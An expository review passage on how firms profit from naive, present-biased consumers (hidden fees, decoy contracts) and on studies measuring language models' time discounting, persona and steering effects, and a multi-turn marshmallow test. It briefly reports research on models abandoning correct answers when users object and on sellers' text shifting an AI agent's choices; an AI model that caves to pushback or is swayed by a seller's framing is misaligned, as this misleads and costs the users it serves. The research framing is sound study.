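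Gabaix and Laibson cite surveys in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, and half of British bank customers said they had no idea what their bank charged for common services. These surveys show that customers are often unaware of prices, but not that firms profit from hiding them. Laibson reports a more direct test, in which Brown, Hossain and Morgan sold iPods in 76 online auctions with different postage charges. If bidders had fully accounted for postage, an extra dollar of postage would have lowered the winning bid by a dollar and left the seller's revenue unchanged. Instead, the extra dollar raised revenue by about $1.13 when bidders saw the charge only at checkout, and by 66 cents when it appeared at the top of the page.

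Disclosure also raised the seller's revenue by about $7, apart from any effect that depended on the size of the charge. On these estimates, hiding the postage increased revenue only if the charge was more than about $15. The sample is small, but it suggests that firms gain from hiding large charges and may earn more by disclosing small ones.

### Contracts that sort customers by naivety

The banks in the example need to know roughly how many of their customers are naive, but not which ones. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, ask what a single seller should offer when customers differ in how well they predict their own tastes. The seller knows that tastes will change, but each customer believes that hers will stay the same with some probability. The seller knows how these probabilities are distributed across customers but not which customer holds which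 belief, so it offers a menu of contracts and lets each customer choose.

For example, suppose a phone company's customers all want to use little data when they sign up, but will want to use a lot a month later. At signing, the service is worth $60 to each of them however much data they use. A month later, they will pay up to $40 extra for heavy use. The company offers two contracts:

- $60 a month, with no way to use more data.
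- $59 a month, with heavy use available for another $39.

A naive customer, who is sure that her tastes won't change, takes the $59 contract to save a dollar, and is later tempted into paying $98. A sophisticated customer knows that her tastes will change and that the $59 contract would lead her to pay $98 for something she now values at $60, so she takes the commitment contract instead. The company doesn't need to know which type a customer is, because the two types choose different contracts.

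Customers between these extremes make the company's problem harder. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance her tastes will stay the same won't take the flexible contract unless its basic price falls to about $50, and then the more confident customers will pay the lower price too. To decide whether the cut is worthwhile, the company has to know how many customers of each kind there are.

A seller that can observe something about its customers may not need a menu. Ru and Schoar found that card issuers aimed back-loaded fees at less-educated households. Their study also used increases in state unemployment insurance, which made customers less likely to run short of money. According to Laibson, issuers then relied more on back-loaded and hidden fees. That makes commercial sense, because a customer who misjudges the fees is profitable only if she can pay them.

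### Why a longer contract can reduce the loss

In the cases discussed so far, competition returns the seller's profit to customers as a group but leaves naive ones with bad terms. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, found a case in which even the naive customer gets close to the best outcome by her long-run preferences, if the contract is long enough.

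In their three-period example, a fully naive customer has β = ½ and δ = 1, and consuming c in a period gives her utility √c. Suppose her total income over the three periods is 81 (in thousands of dollars, say), the interest rate is zero, and she hands all her income to a firm that pays for her consumption. Under her long-run preferences, the best plan is to consume 27 in each period. But she is already present-biased when she signs the contract, so among fixed plans she prefers 54 now and 13.5 in each later period.

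A firm can win her over with a flexible contract. It gives her 36 in period 1, followed by a choice:

- Nothing in period 2 and 225 in period 3.
- 36 in period 2 and 9 in period 3.

When she signs, she expects to wait for the 225, so she values the contract at 6 + ½ × 15 = 13.5, compared with 11.0 for the fixed plan. In period 2, waiting is worth ½ × 15 = 7.5 to her, and the other option is worth 6 + ½ × 3, also 7.5. A tiny improvement in the other option makes her take it, so the firm never has to pay the 225, which is a decoy. She consumes 36, 36 and 9, which add up to 81, so the firm breaks even.

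| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the naive customer expects | 36 | 0 | 225 | 21.0 |
| What she gets | 36 | 36 | 9 | 15.0 |
| What a sophisticated customer gets | 54 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| Best by her long-run preferences | 27 | 27 | 27 | 15.6 |

The naive customer does better than the sophisticated one, because the decoy stops her from taking too much at the start. Suppose the firm offers her one more unit of utility in period 2. She discounts the decoy by β in that period, so the firm can make the decoy worth 1/β units more and still get her to give it up. At signing she values this increase at β × 1/β = 1. Competing firms therefore give period 2 the same weight as period 1. Present bias affects only the weight on the last period, where an extra unit of utility lets the firm make the decoy worth just one unit more, which she values at β.

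If the contract has more periods, she keeps putting off the sacrifice. Each time, she expects to go without in the next period in return for a large reward at the end, but then takes an option that moves the sacrifice one period later, until it falls in the last period. With twelve periods and the same average income, she consumes 28.8 in each of the first eleven and 7.2 in the last. Her loss falls from 3.8% of the best long-run value to 1.0%, and with sixty periods it falls to 0.2%.

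In this example, the total loss stays at roughly 0.6 units of utility and shrinks only as a share of total utility over a longer life. Gottlieb and Zhang prove a stronger result by assuming that δ is below 1. A bad final period then counts for less the further away it is, and the total loss approaches zero. A sophisticated customer's loss does not approach zero, because she takes too much in period 1 however long the contract lasts.

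A slightly naive customer gets the same contract as a completely naive one, as in Heidhues and Kőszegi's loan model. But naivety hurt the borrower in the loan example, whereas this customer's long-run value would fall from 15.0 to 14.7 if she learned how present-biased she is. The borrower's present bias didn't affect which loan she signed, so a sophisticated borrower got the best possible one. This customer's present bias also affects which contract she signs, and the decoy partly corrects that effect.

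*Corrigendum* (Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2023) added a condition to the theorem. The loss vanishes if the market has an equilibrium, but it may not have one. The decoy has to be worth 15 units of utility to the customer in a single period. If utility has no upper limit, the firm can always promise enough consumption to provide that. If no amount of consumption could give her more than 12, the firm couldn't make that promise, and a rival could always profit by pushing more of the promised consumption into the future. This problem can arise under the original theorem, which assumed that utility has an upper limit. The corrected version guarantees an equilibrium if utility has no upper limit. It also guarantees one when utility has a limit, provided that income is low enough and the interest rate doesn't exceed the rate at which she discounts the future.

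Gottlieb and Zhang suggest two ways to read their result. If models like theirs describe markets well, regulators needn't correct for present bias where contracts are long. If present bias does cause large losses in such markets, the models must leave something out. Economists usually take a period in these models to be a day at most, so even a one-year contract should count as long. The large overpayments at gyms therefore favour the second reading, and Gottlieb and Zhang identify several things the models could be missing.

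### What the long contract needs

The firm must know how strong the customer's present bias is. If it doesn't, a consistent customer can take the contract designed for the naive one and wait for the 225. She then receives 261 in return for 81. To keep such customers away, firms give the more biased ones contracts with too little saving, and the resulting loss doesn't fade as the contract gets longer. Firms that know β don't also need to know β̂, because every naive customer gets the same contract and sophisticated customers don't want it.

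The customer must also deal with only one firm. If she can borrow elsewhere in period 2, she can choose the decoy and live on a loan secured against the 225, so no firm could afford to offer it. Gottlieb and Zhang show that firms then can't provide any commitment, and the customer saves and borrows in each period according to her present bias. They name credit cards as a market where this happens. Letting her switch firms is less harmful, because firms can make her pay in advance, which gives her a reason to stay. Her loss still vanishes compared with what a consistent customer could get under the same restriction.

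Competition affects who gets the benefit. If the customer's alternative is the fixed plan of 54, 13.5 and 13.5, a firm without rivals could offer her 24 in period 1 and then a choice between 150 in period 3 and a smoother 24 in period 2 and 7 in period 3. She would find this as attractive as the fixed plan because she expects to choose the 150. She would then take the 24 and 7, and the firm would keep 26 of her 81. Judged by her long-run preferences, her utility would be 12.4, compared with 14.7 under the fixed plan. With a long enough contract, a firm without rivals wastes almost nothing but still leaves her worse off than if she had refused.

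Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz, in *Long-term Employment Relations When Agents Are Present Biased*, find something similar in a job that could last indefinitely. The employer offers two contracts, one that the worker plans to choose later and one that he actually chooses. Because he expects to choose the first one later, he stays in a job that is worse than his outside option. So a long relationship protects a naive person only if the other side has to compete for him.

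The result also depends on the contract being for something pleasant. Suppose someone with β = ½ has 21 hours of work to finish in three periods, and the unpleasantness of each period's work rises with the square of the hours. The best plan is seven hours in each period. A sophisticated agent would do 4.2, 8.4 and 8.4 hours. A naive agent does 3, 6 and 12 under the contract, because she keeps choosing to do a little now and expects to finish the rest in the next period. More time makes this worse, because each added period is another chance to postpone. With five periods, more than half the work falls in the last one.

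Present bias might also vary from one month to the next. Citanna and Siconolfi (2022), in *Naïve stochastic present bias and credit*, point out that stress from a divorce, a new baby or a lost job may change how much a person procrastinates. In their model, lenders know how likely each degree of bias is, while the customer is too optimistic. They prove that the loss then doesn't vanish as the contract gets longer, even though lenders compete and know at least as much as the customer when she signs.

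The decoy in the three-period example cost the firm nothing because the customer never chose it. If there were a one-in-ten chance that she would be patient in period 2 and wait for the 225, the contract would cost the firm an average of 0.1 × 261 + 0.9 × 81 = 99, for an average loss of 18. Lenders must therefore offer options that they can afford to honour. The customer's consumption then varies with how patient she happens to be, and it does so throughout the contract rather than only in the final period.

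Some customers respond to this uncertainty by saving more, so the naive may borrow less than the sophisticated. Citanna and Siconolfi find that a customer who is too pessimistic gets the same contract as a sophisticated one, which suggests that optimism harms customers, rather than error in general. Their result requires some technical conditions, including an upper limit on utility. But variation in patience seems at least as realistic as a β that never changes, and Chatterjee and Garrett also assume it in their model of late-payment penalties.

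### Do customers learn from fees?

A hidden fee is profitable only while enough customers keep paying it. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model so that customers face the same fee repeatedly, and they assume that naive customers pay it a certain number of times before learning to avoid it. Suppose the $90 fee could arise ten times. A $20 fee that everyone pays each time would bring in $200 per customer. If half the customers start out naive, the $90 fee brings in more only if those customers pay it at least five times. If naive customers learned after two payments, the $90 fee would bring in at most $180 per customer, even if everyone started out naive.

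Customers do seem to learn something about avoiding fees by paying them. Gabaix and Laibson cite research by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that bank customers pay less in extra fees the longer they have been with the bank. But customers who paid the most may also have closed their accounts, which would produce a similar decline, just as the optimists may have dropped out of the payday study.

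The lesson may not last. Gabaix and Laibson expect forgetting and distraction to undo some of it, particularly when the fee is small, though they don't measure how quickly this happens. They also note that new customers keep arriving and firms keep inventing new charges. They think each fee starts out hidden and expensive, then becomes cheaper as more people notice it.

Customers also find it easier to learn from a fee than from a failure of self-control. A fee appears on a statement with a date and an amount, but a gym member gets no such record of the visits she didn't make. Even long-standing members often predict more visits than they make.

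Gottlieb and Zhang add that a customer may gain nothing by learning a little about her own bias. If her β is 0.7 and she revises her β̂ from 1 to 0.9, she gets the same contract and makes the same choices as before. Under a long, exclusive contract, she would be worse off if she learned her true β. Learning does help when the problem is hidden fees, since the bank customer who discovers the $90 fee saves $70.

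### Gyms, credit and subscriptions

The three markets differ in which of these conditions they meet.

| | Gyms | Consumer credit | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecasts | Common | Likely among card borrowers, uncommon among experienced payday borrowers | Uncommon among the newspaper's readers, more common among those who took the trial |
| Sellers can profit from them | Yes, through flat fees | Yes, and some issuers target customers | Yes, but the newspaper couldn't identify naive readers well |
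| Hidden terms | Few at the New England clubs | Often, in penalties and later rates | Sometimes, in how hard it is to cancel |
| Exclusive contracts | No | Rarely, for cards | No |
| Slow learning | Yes | Varies with the product | Likely when charges go unnoticed |

A gym can profit from its members' mistakes without hiding anything. The New England clubs offered ten-visit passes alongside their memberships, and anyone could compare the prices, but members misjudged how often they would go. A rival that corrected their forecasts would face the same difficulty as the honest bank, since a member who learned that she would go four times a month could buy passes at her existing club. Whichever club she chose would then receive about $44 a month from her instead of $75. Long contracts are unlikely to help either, because exercise takes effort and a naive member can always put it off.

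Credit comes closest to meeting all the conditions for customers to lose. Card issuers compete hard for new customers on the introductory rate, but the penalties are in terms that many borrowers don't expect to matter. A borrower can hold several cards, so no single issuer's contract can restrain her spending. Most experienced payday borrowers, however, predict their borrowing correctly, so their losses come mainly from present bias itself and from the price of the loan.

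With subscriptions, customers' protection depends most on whether they pay attention. The newspaper's readers knew the price and could cancel easily, and automatic renewal earned the publisher little extra because so many of them foresaw their own inertia. A seller of a cheaper service is more likely to keep customers who never check their bills, since a charge of a few dollars a month is easy to miss and hardly worth remembering.

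## How language models trade off sooner and later rewards

Customers may soon leave some of these decisions to software. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) quotes the head of Visa on the company's vision for AI agents "to buy on your behalf". Such agents run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text from human writing. That writing includes many accounts of people putting off cancelling a subscription, as well as advice against doing so. It isn't obvious whether a model that has learned from both will choose patiently, show a present bias or do neither consistently.

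Researchers have mostly studied how language models weigh sooner and later rewards by giving them the test that psychologists and economists use on people, a choice between some money now and more later.

### From choices to a discount rate

A single choice puts a limit on how steeply someone discounts. Suppose a person can have $31 today or $85 in a week. On the hyperbolic curve D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt), with t in days, the two are worth the same if k = (85/31 − 1) / 7, or about 0.25. A person who takes the $31 has a higher k than that, and one who waits has a lower k. Kirby's questionnaire, a standard instrument in psychology, asks 27 such questions with different sums and delays. The fitted k is the value that matches the most answers, and the share it matches shows how consistent the person was.

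In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the questionnaire to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and to versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The fitted k was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for the other three, compared with 0.013 for a human control group. The human k makes $100 today equivalent to $139 in 30 days, while the models' values make it equivalent to only $105 to $108. The models' answers were 89% to 93% consistent, slightly below the humans' 96%.

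Finding the shape of a model's discount curve takes more questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to a model's choices to find the later sum at which it would pick each option half the time. If that sum is $1,100 after a year, the model values a dollar a year from now at 1/1.1, or about 91 cents. Repeating this for every delay gives the discount curve, and one can then check whether an exponential or a hyperbola fits it better.

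For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the hyperbola fitted closely and the exponential poorly. Across models, the hyperbola's fit improved with scale while the exponential's got worse. Mazeika and colleagues consider this highly significant because people also tend to discount hyperbolically and because a hyperbola leaves more weight on the distant future. But they excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the remaining models. A hyperbola can also still be steep, because the weight it leaves on the future depends on k as well as on the shape.

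Simple interest also produces a hyperbola. Someone who wants 10% for each year of waiting, without compounding, asks for $1,100 after one year or $1,500 after five in place of $1,000 now. She values a dollar received in t years at 1 / (1 + 0.1t) dollars today, which is a hyperbola. With compound interest, she would ask for $1,610 after five years. A model that multiplies a yearly percentage by the number of years would therefore produce a hyperbolic curve without any special preference for the present, and a good hyperbolic fit can't rule out this explanation.

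Fish and colleagues express patience as an annual interest rate. They asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. They used 240 later offers and repeated each one 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repetitions. For every annual rate from 0% to 20%, in steps of 0.1 percentage points, they worked out what someone with that rate would choose, then picked the rate that best matched each model's choices. The reliability score is 1 minus the remaining gap between those predicted choices and the model's, so a model whose choices matched a single rate perfectly would score 1. The table gives half of the results.

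| Model | Implied annual rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 |

These rows include the highest and lowest rates and reliability scores among the 16 models. Newer models tended to be more reliable but not steadily more patient, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was about twice its predecessor's.

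The results make a strong present bias unlikely, at least about money and in the more reliable models. A chooser with a β of 0.95, a milder bias than any of the human estimates given earlier, would want more than $105 to wait at all. She would refuse every one-month offer, since the largest was $105, but would accept a modest rate over five years. No single interest rate describes both choices well, so her reliability score would be roughly 0.75 at best. Six of the 16 models scored 0.94 or higher.

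Mildly hyperbolic discounting, however, would hardly affect the score. At 5% a year, using simple instead of compound interest changes the choice for only three of the 140 five-year sums. GPT-5's score of 0.98 is therefore compatible with either exponential or mildly hyperbolic discounting.

### Do the choices follow a curve at all?

A questionnaire can produce a fitted k even when no k describes the choices well. To check for this, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum in each of the 27 questions until the model's answer changed, going up to 20 times the immediate sum. Each switch point implies its own k. If Qwen3-4B discounted with a k of 0.0025, all its switch points should give roughly that figure.

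They also repeated the search with two modified prompts. With one, the model had to write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought). With the other, it had to answer as a heroin user, because Kirby's original research found that heroin patients discounted more steeply than controls, with a k of 0.025.

| Model and prompt | Questions with a switch point | Mean k | Median k |
|---|---|---|---|
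| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 27 | 0.076 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 24 | 0.088 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-4B, written reasoning | 10 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-4B, both | 3 | 0.226 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 9 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning | 12 | 0.086 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B, both | 13 | 0.051 | 0.012 |

With the plain prompt, the smaller model's switch points give an average k thirty times the one from its questionnaire. The model is about five times as patient as the human controls by the questionnaire, but slightly less patient by its median switch point. The averages leave out every question without a switch point, including some where the model chose the sooner reward however large the later reward offered. When it wrote out its reasoning, Qwen3-4B took $31 today over $620 in a week.

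The main finding, that models discount several times less steeply than people, holds on the questionnaire but not when the same models are questioned more closely. One possible explanation is that Qwen3-4B responds to the size of the later sum and mostly ignores the delay. Someone who always wanted a third more for waiting, however long the wait, would have a k of about 0.05 for a week and 0.002 for six months. Scoring the questionnaire would still produce a single k, even though no single value would fit both delays.

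Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested more directly whether models weigh the delay against the reward. They offered sums of $6 to $85 with delays of up to 180 days and fitted the formula

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d × d + b_p × r)

Here d is the delay between the two payments, r is the premium (the later sum divided by the sooner one, minus 1), and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The two options are equally likely to be chosen when r = −(b₀ + b_d × d) / b_p. For anyone who discounts in the ordinary way, b_d is negative and b_p is positive, so this premium rises with the delay.

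Qwen3-4B demanded smaller premiums for longer waits. Most of the other models, from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, also showed no orderly trade-off between delay and premium. The clear exception was Qwen3-8B, which demanded larger premiums for longer waits but discounted only weakly over short ones.

The study's design may explain part of the disorder. In one of the two sets of questions, Tak and colleagues paired each smaller sum with only one delay, which makes the effects of delay and premium harder to separate. But the failures seem too widespread for this to explain them fully, and Qwen3-8B showed a sensible pattern under the same design.

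These results don't contradict the high reliability scores in *EconEvals*, which tested much more capable models. Orderly discounting seems to appear as models improve. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Tak and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and still got the clearest pattern from the smaller Qwen3-8B.

### Why the studies disagree about patience

Early studies found models less patient than people. Goli and Singh reported this in 2024 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since replaced. The evidence that newer models are more patient is mixed. The implied discount rate fell by more than half between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, but Gemini's rose. The later studies also asked different questions, which makes their results harder to compare with the early ones.

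Even the recent studies that describe models as patient differ on how patient they are. A Claude model with a k of 0.0016 would want $129 in six months to give up $100 today. At the rates Fish and colleagues found, Claude models would accept $103 to $106. The two teams may have used different versions of Claude, and a questionnaire with 27 fixed offers gives only a rough estimate of k. Fish and colleagues' offers were also far closer together. Someone with the k of Kirby's human controls would have turned down all of them. The largest was $250 in five years, and that person would have wanted about $2,470 to wait that long.

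People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, according to the review of human research in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025). If models have picked up the same tendency, a model should discount $20 more steeply than $1,000. Comparing a model's answers about one sum with people's answers about another could then make the model look more or less patient than it is.

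Small changes to the prompt seem to have little effect on the best models. Fish and colleagues gave the user 36 different names and found that the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the implied rate, while the names had no detectable effect. But a persona is more relevant to the answer than a name is, and it can change the result considerably. On the questionnaire, answering as a heroin user raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models, close to the doubling among real patients.

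When the models also had to write out their reasoning, the persona had opposite effects on them. Qwen3-4B hardly responded to the size of the delayed reward, giving the same one-line preference for $20 today whether the alternative was $55 or $400 in a week. Qwen3-8B chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, often explaining that patience would help its recovery. It even preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 today. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that it was drawing on writing about overcoming addiction, which mostly encourages people to resist temptation.

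A model's written reasoning doesn't always explain its answer, either. When Qwen3-4B was offered $47 today or $924 in 160 days, its reasoning favored the $47, and it chose the $47. When the later amount was $925, its reasoning favored the $47 in nearly the same words, but it chose the $925. Tak and colleagues found that models with a built-in thinking stage satisfy the basic axioms of rational choice more often than models without one, but Qwen3-4B treated delay backwards even with thinking switched on.

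### Choosing money that arrives too late

Disagreements about patience are hard to judge because no single discount rate is correct. Rios-Sialer and colleagues avoided this problem with a test in which patience shouldn't matter. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years, and most prompts set a deadline by which the outcome had to count. If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so a coherent chooser takes it. Each of 30 models answered 960 versions, which varied the deadline, the reward, the order of the options, their labels and the description of the situation.

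The researchers mainly tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B without a thinking stage. With deadlines of one to five years, it chose the undeliverable option 47% to 53% of the time, because in effect it picked whichever option was listed first rather than guessing at random. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it gave the same answer in both orders in only 6% of pairs with a one-year deadline, none with a two-year deadline and 6% with a five-year deadline.

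The original Qwen3-4B was worse. It chose the undeliverable money 55% of the time with a one-year deadline and 92% of the time with a five-year one, as if a longer deadline justified a longer wait even when the wait was still too long. The frontier models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, o3 and the Claude models) correctly took the $20,000 in 95% to 100% of these cases. The failure is therefore typical of small models, not of language models in general.

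Rios-Sialer and colleagues doubt that the Claude models were reasoning about the deadline. The models almost never chose the ten-year option when the deadline was under ten years and almost always chose it when the deadline was exactly ten, which the researchers interpret as a crude rule of choosing the short-term option for any deadline under ten years. But perfect reasoning would produce the same jump, because the larger sum arrives after ten years. Moving its arrival to year four, for example, would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that understood the problem would switch at four years and one with a fixed rule would still switch at ten.

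The researchers have better evidence from the prompts with longer deadlines or no deadline. With no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option every time it was listed second but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. Averaging the two orders would give 62% and suggest a mild preference for waiting that the model doesn't have. Claude Opus 4.7 was much steadier, at 96% and 92% in the two orders.

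GPT-5.4 waited more often when the later reward was larger. Without a deadline, it waited for $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and for $300,000 in all of them. Waiting ten years for $100,000 instead of taking $20,000 in six months returns more than 18% a year. An agent with an implied discount rate near 5%, like most of the models in *EconEvals*, should choose to wait every time. GPT-5.4 may have been allowing for the risk that the money wouldn't be paid in ten years, or it may discount large, distant sums differently from $100. In either case, the discount rate from one test doesn't apply to the other.

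### Changing a model's patience from inside and outside

Researchers can change the numbers a language model computes on the way to an answer, whereas people can't easily adjust their own β. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the ones in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that handle short-term and long-term preferences. They trained simple classifiers to detect the preference from each layer's activity, and copied activity from one prompt's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. Several methods pointed to the second half of the stack, especially the attention component of layer 24.

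While the model was answering, the researchers then added the direction in its activity that separates short-term from long-term choices. At layer 22 and a strength of 50, this made long-term completions about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones, and pushing in the opposite direction favoured short-term ones. In open-ended answers, the wording shifted between dealing with immediate problems and planning strategy. At a strength of 60, the text became worse.

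The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive. It comes from one small model, and the test scored a preference for long-term over short-term answers. It didn't measure how much extra money it would take for the model to choose a given wait, so it's unclear whether the intervention changed anything like a discount rate or just made the model mention the long run more often.

Sadness makes people less willing to wait, so Tak and colleagues tried to change models' patience by telling the models they were sad or by adding a sadness direction to their activations. Neither method consistently produced an orderly relation between the premium for waiting and the willingness to wait. If a model's choices didn't reflect the delay sensibly to begin with, it is unclear what making it more impatient would mean.

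A seller dealing with someone else's AI agent normally can't change its internal activity, but he can write text that it will read. Mazyaki and colleagues define a model's "manipulability of time orientation" as the change in its choices between a prompt that favours the future and one that favours the present. They report that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options under future-oriented prompts. This responsiveness is useful to a user who wants to set her assistant's priorities, but it might also help a seller whose sales page stresses how little is due today.

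### Choices made on one occasion

A model that changed its preferences because of a sales page would be suggestible, which isn't the same as being dynamically inconsistent. Most of the choices above are between money now and money later, offered on a single occasion, so they have the same limitation as the one-session tests of people.

Some of Tak and colleagues' questions come closer to testing for present bias, because they delay both payments. They asked about a sum today and a larger one in two weeks, and also about the same sums in two and four weeks, and in four and six. A model that took $20 today over $25 in two weeks, but chose the $25 when both payments were two weeks further away, would violate stationarity, as the quasi-hyperbolic customer did with her $100 and $120. However, the formula they fitted uses only the gap between the payments, so it treats all three questions as the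 same. The fitted surfaces therefore can't show whether a model gives extra weight to being paid today.

The deadline test also puts both payments in the future, at six months and ten years, but it has no matching version that offers the smaller sum immediately. An experimenter would also have to offer the choice again later, as Halevy did with his students. But a model that starts each conversation afresh has no earlier plan to break unless its prompt or stored notes include one.

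### Whose patience is it?

A language model has no use for $100 and loses nothing by waiting a month, so it isn't clear whose impatience a fitted discount rate describes. Mazeika and colleagues ask models which outcomes they would prefer and treat the answers as evidence of the models' own values. Fish and colleagues ask a model to choose on behalf of a user it knows nothing about. A sensible adviser might then compare the offer with what the user could earn on savings. Fourteen of the 16 implied rates are between 3.8% and 7.5%, which is about what that comparison would produce. These rates may therefore reflect a belief about interest rates more than any attitude to waiting.

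The same models readily apply a different rate when instructed to. In a further experiment, Fish and colleagues told them that the user wanted choices consistent with a particular annual rate, between 1% and 20%, and offered sooner and later sums that such a user would value almost equally. All 15 models in this experiment chose correctly at least 94% of the time. The original rates therefore seem to be defaults that a one-sentence instruction can replace.

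When a model imitates someone, a patient answer can be a mistake. Qwen3-4B became less patient on the questionnaire when given the heroin persona, but its k of 0.0041 was only a sixth of the real patients' 0.025. Rios-Sialer and colleagues warn against using such models to stand in for patients in research or training. Mazyaki and colleagues found that even the reasoning models only partly adjusted their choices to the identity and location of the person they were choosing for. They also found that models that reasoned correctly about time orientation took a future-oriented view when deciding for themselves as AIs. This is another reason not to infer how patient a user or a typical person is from a model's own answers.

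An assistant that discounts exponentially can still lose a customer money by following her inconsistent instructions. Suppose she tells it on Sunday to book Tuesday's gym class, which has a cancellation fee, and on Tuesday tells it to cancel. If it obeys, she pays the fee because she changed her mind.

An assistant can also cost its user money when both are consistent. Suppose a user owes $2,500 on a credit card at 16% interest, and her assistant, using its default discount rate of about 5%, turns down $100 now for $106 in a year. If she had put the $100 toward the card today, she would have owed $116 less by then.

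## Testing whether a language model can be exploited over time

The gym studies compared how members wanted to behave, how they expected to behave and what they did. An experimenter can measure the same three things in a language model. She asks it in advance which option it would choose for a later date (its plan), asks separately which option it will choose when the date comes (its prediction), then offers the choice on that date and records it. If the choice differs from the plan and nothing relevant has changed, the model is dynamically inconsistent. If its predictions are also wrong, usually in the same direction, it resembles a naive or partly naive customer, and a seller could design a contract around the error.

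The discount rates that researchers have fitted to models' answers come from single occasions, so at most they describe plans.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

In the Stanford marshmallow test, a child could eat one treat at once or hold out for two. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave language models a 20-step version. At each step the model answered either "I eat the marshmallow", which scored 1 point and ended the run, or "I wait". Waiting through all 20 steps scored 2 points. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, the researchers varied the age of the character the model played, how strongly that character craved marshmallows, whether the model could see its peers' choices, and whether it had to question itself before answering.

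The models claimed early in 17.6% of runs, including 6.2% at the first step and about 11% after waiting at least once. The 17.6% seems to be an average that gives each condition equal weight, because the 14,025 early claims are 16.6% of all runs.

No fixed β and δ can produce this pattern, although it looks like a failure of willpower. With n steps to go, one marshmallow now is worth 1, and two at the end are worth 2βδⁿ. If β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, waiting is worth 1.15 with 20 steps to go, 1.27 with ten and 1.39 with one. The remaining wait gets shorter at each step, so an agent that waits at the first step has more reason to wait at every later step. If δ is 0.97, waiting is worth only 0.76 at the start, and the agent claims at once. Foresight doesn't change this, because an agent that expected to give in later would get one marshmallow either way and would rather have it now.

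The $100 in the earlier example became tempting on day 30 because it was then available immediately. Here the smaller reward is immediate at every step, and only the larger one gets closer. A hyperbolic curve gives the same result as the quasi-hyperbolic one.

Noise could explain many of the claims made after the first step, because the researchers used a setting that lets a model answer the same prompt differently on different runs. If every model had a 0.7% chance of claiming at each of those steps, about as many runs would have ended early as actually did. But the rate at the first step was about nine times as high, so constant noise can't explain all the claims.

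The roles explain much of the rest. At any given step, the odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high for a model playing a child as for one playing an adult, and 5.6 times as high for one playing a senior. Telling the model that it craved marshmallows raised the odds about fourfold compared with not mentioning cravings. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, nearly every run lasted to the end. A model that claims the marshmallow while playing a child who craves one is arguably following the prompt.

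Accumulated context is a third candidate, since each prompt included the history of the run. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, became more likely to claim again in the last few steps. The reasons models wrote before claiming also changed. Cravings were the stated reason for 43% of early claims but 16% of late ones, and about a fifth of late claims cited fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably reproducing the way people write about self-control, because nothing in a model gets tired.

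All eight models are small, old or both by the standards of late 2026, and they varied widely in how many early claims they made. GPT-4o-mini made 15 of the 13,780 early claims that the researchers classified, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1 together made 57%. The researchers didn't ask the models for a plan at the start, so even a run that ended at step 15 doesn't show that a model broke its plan.

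### Do models know what they will do?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. It measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict those rates. It used nine sets of tests and 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

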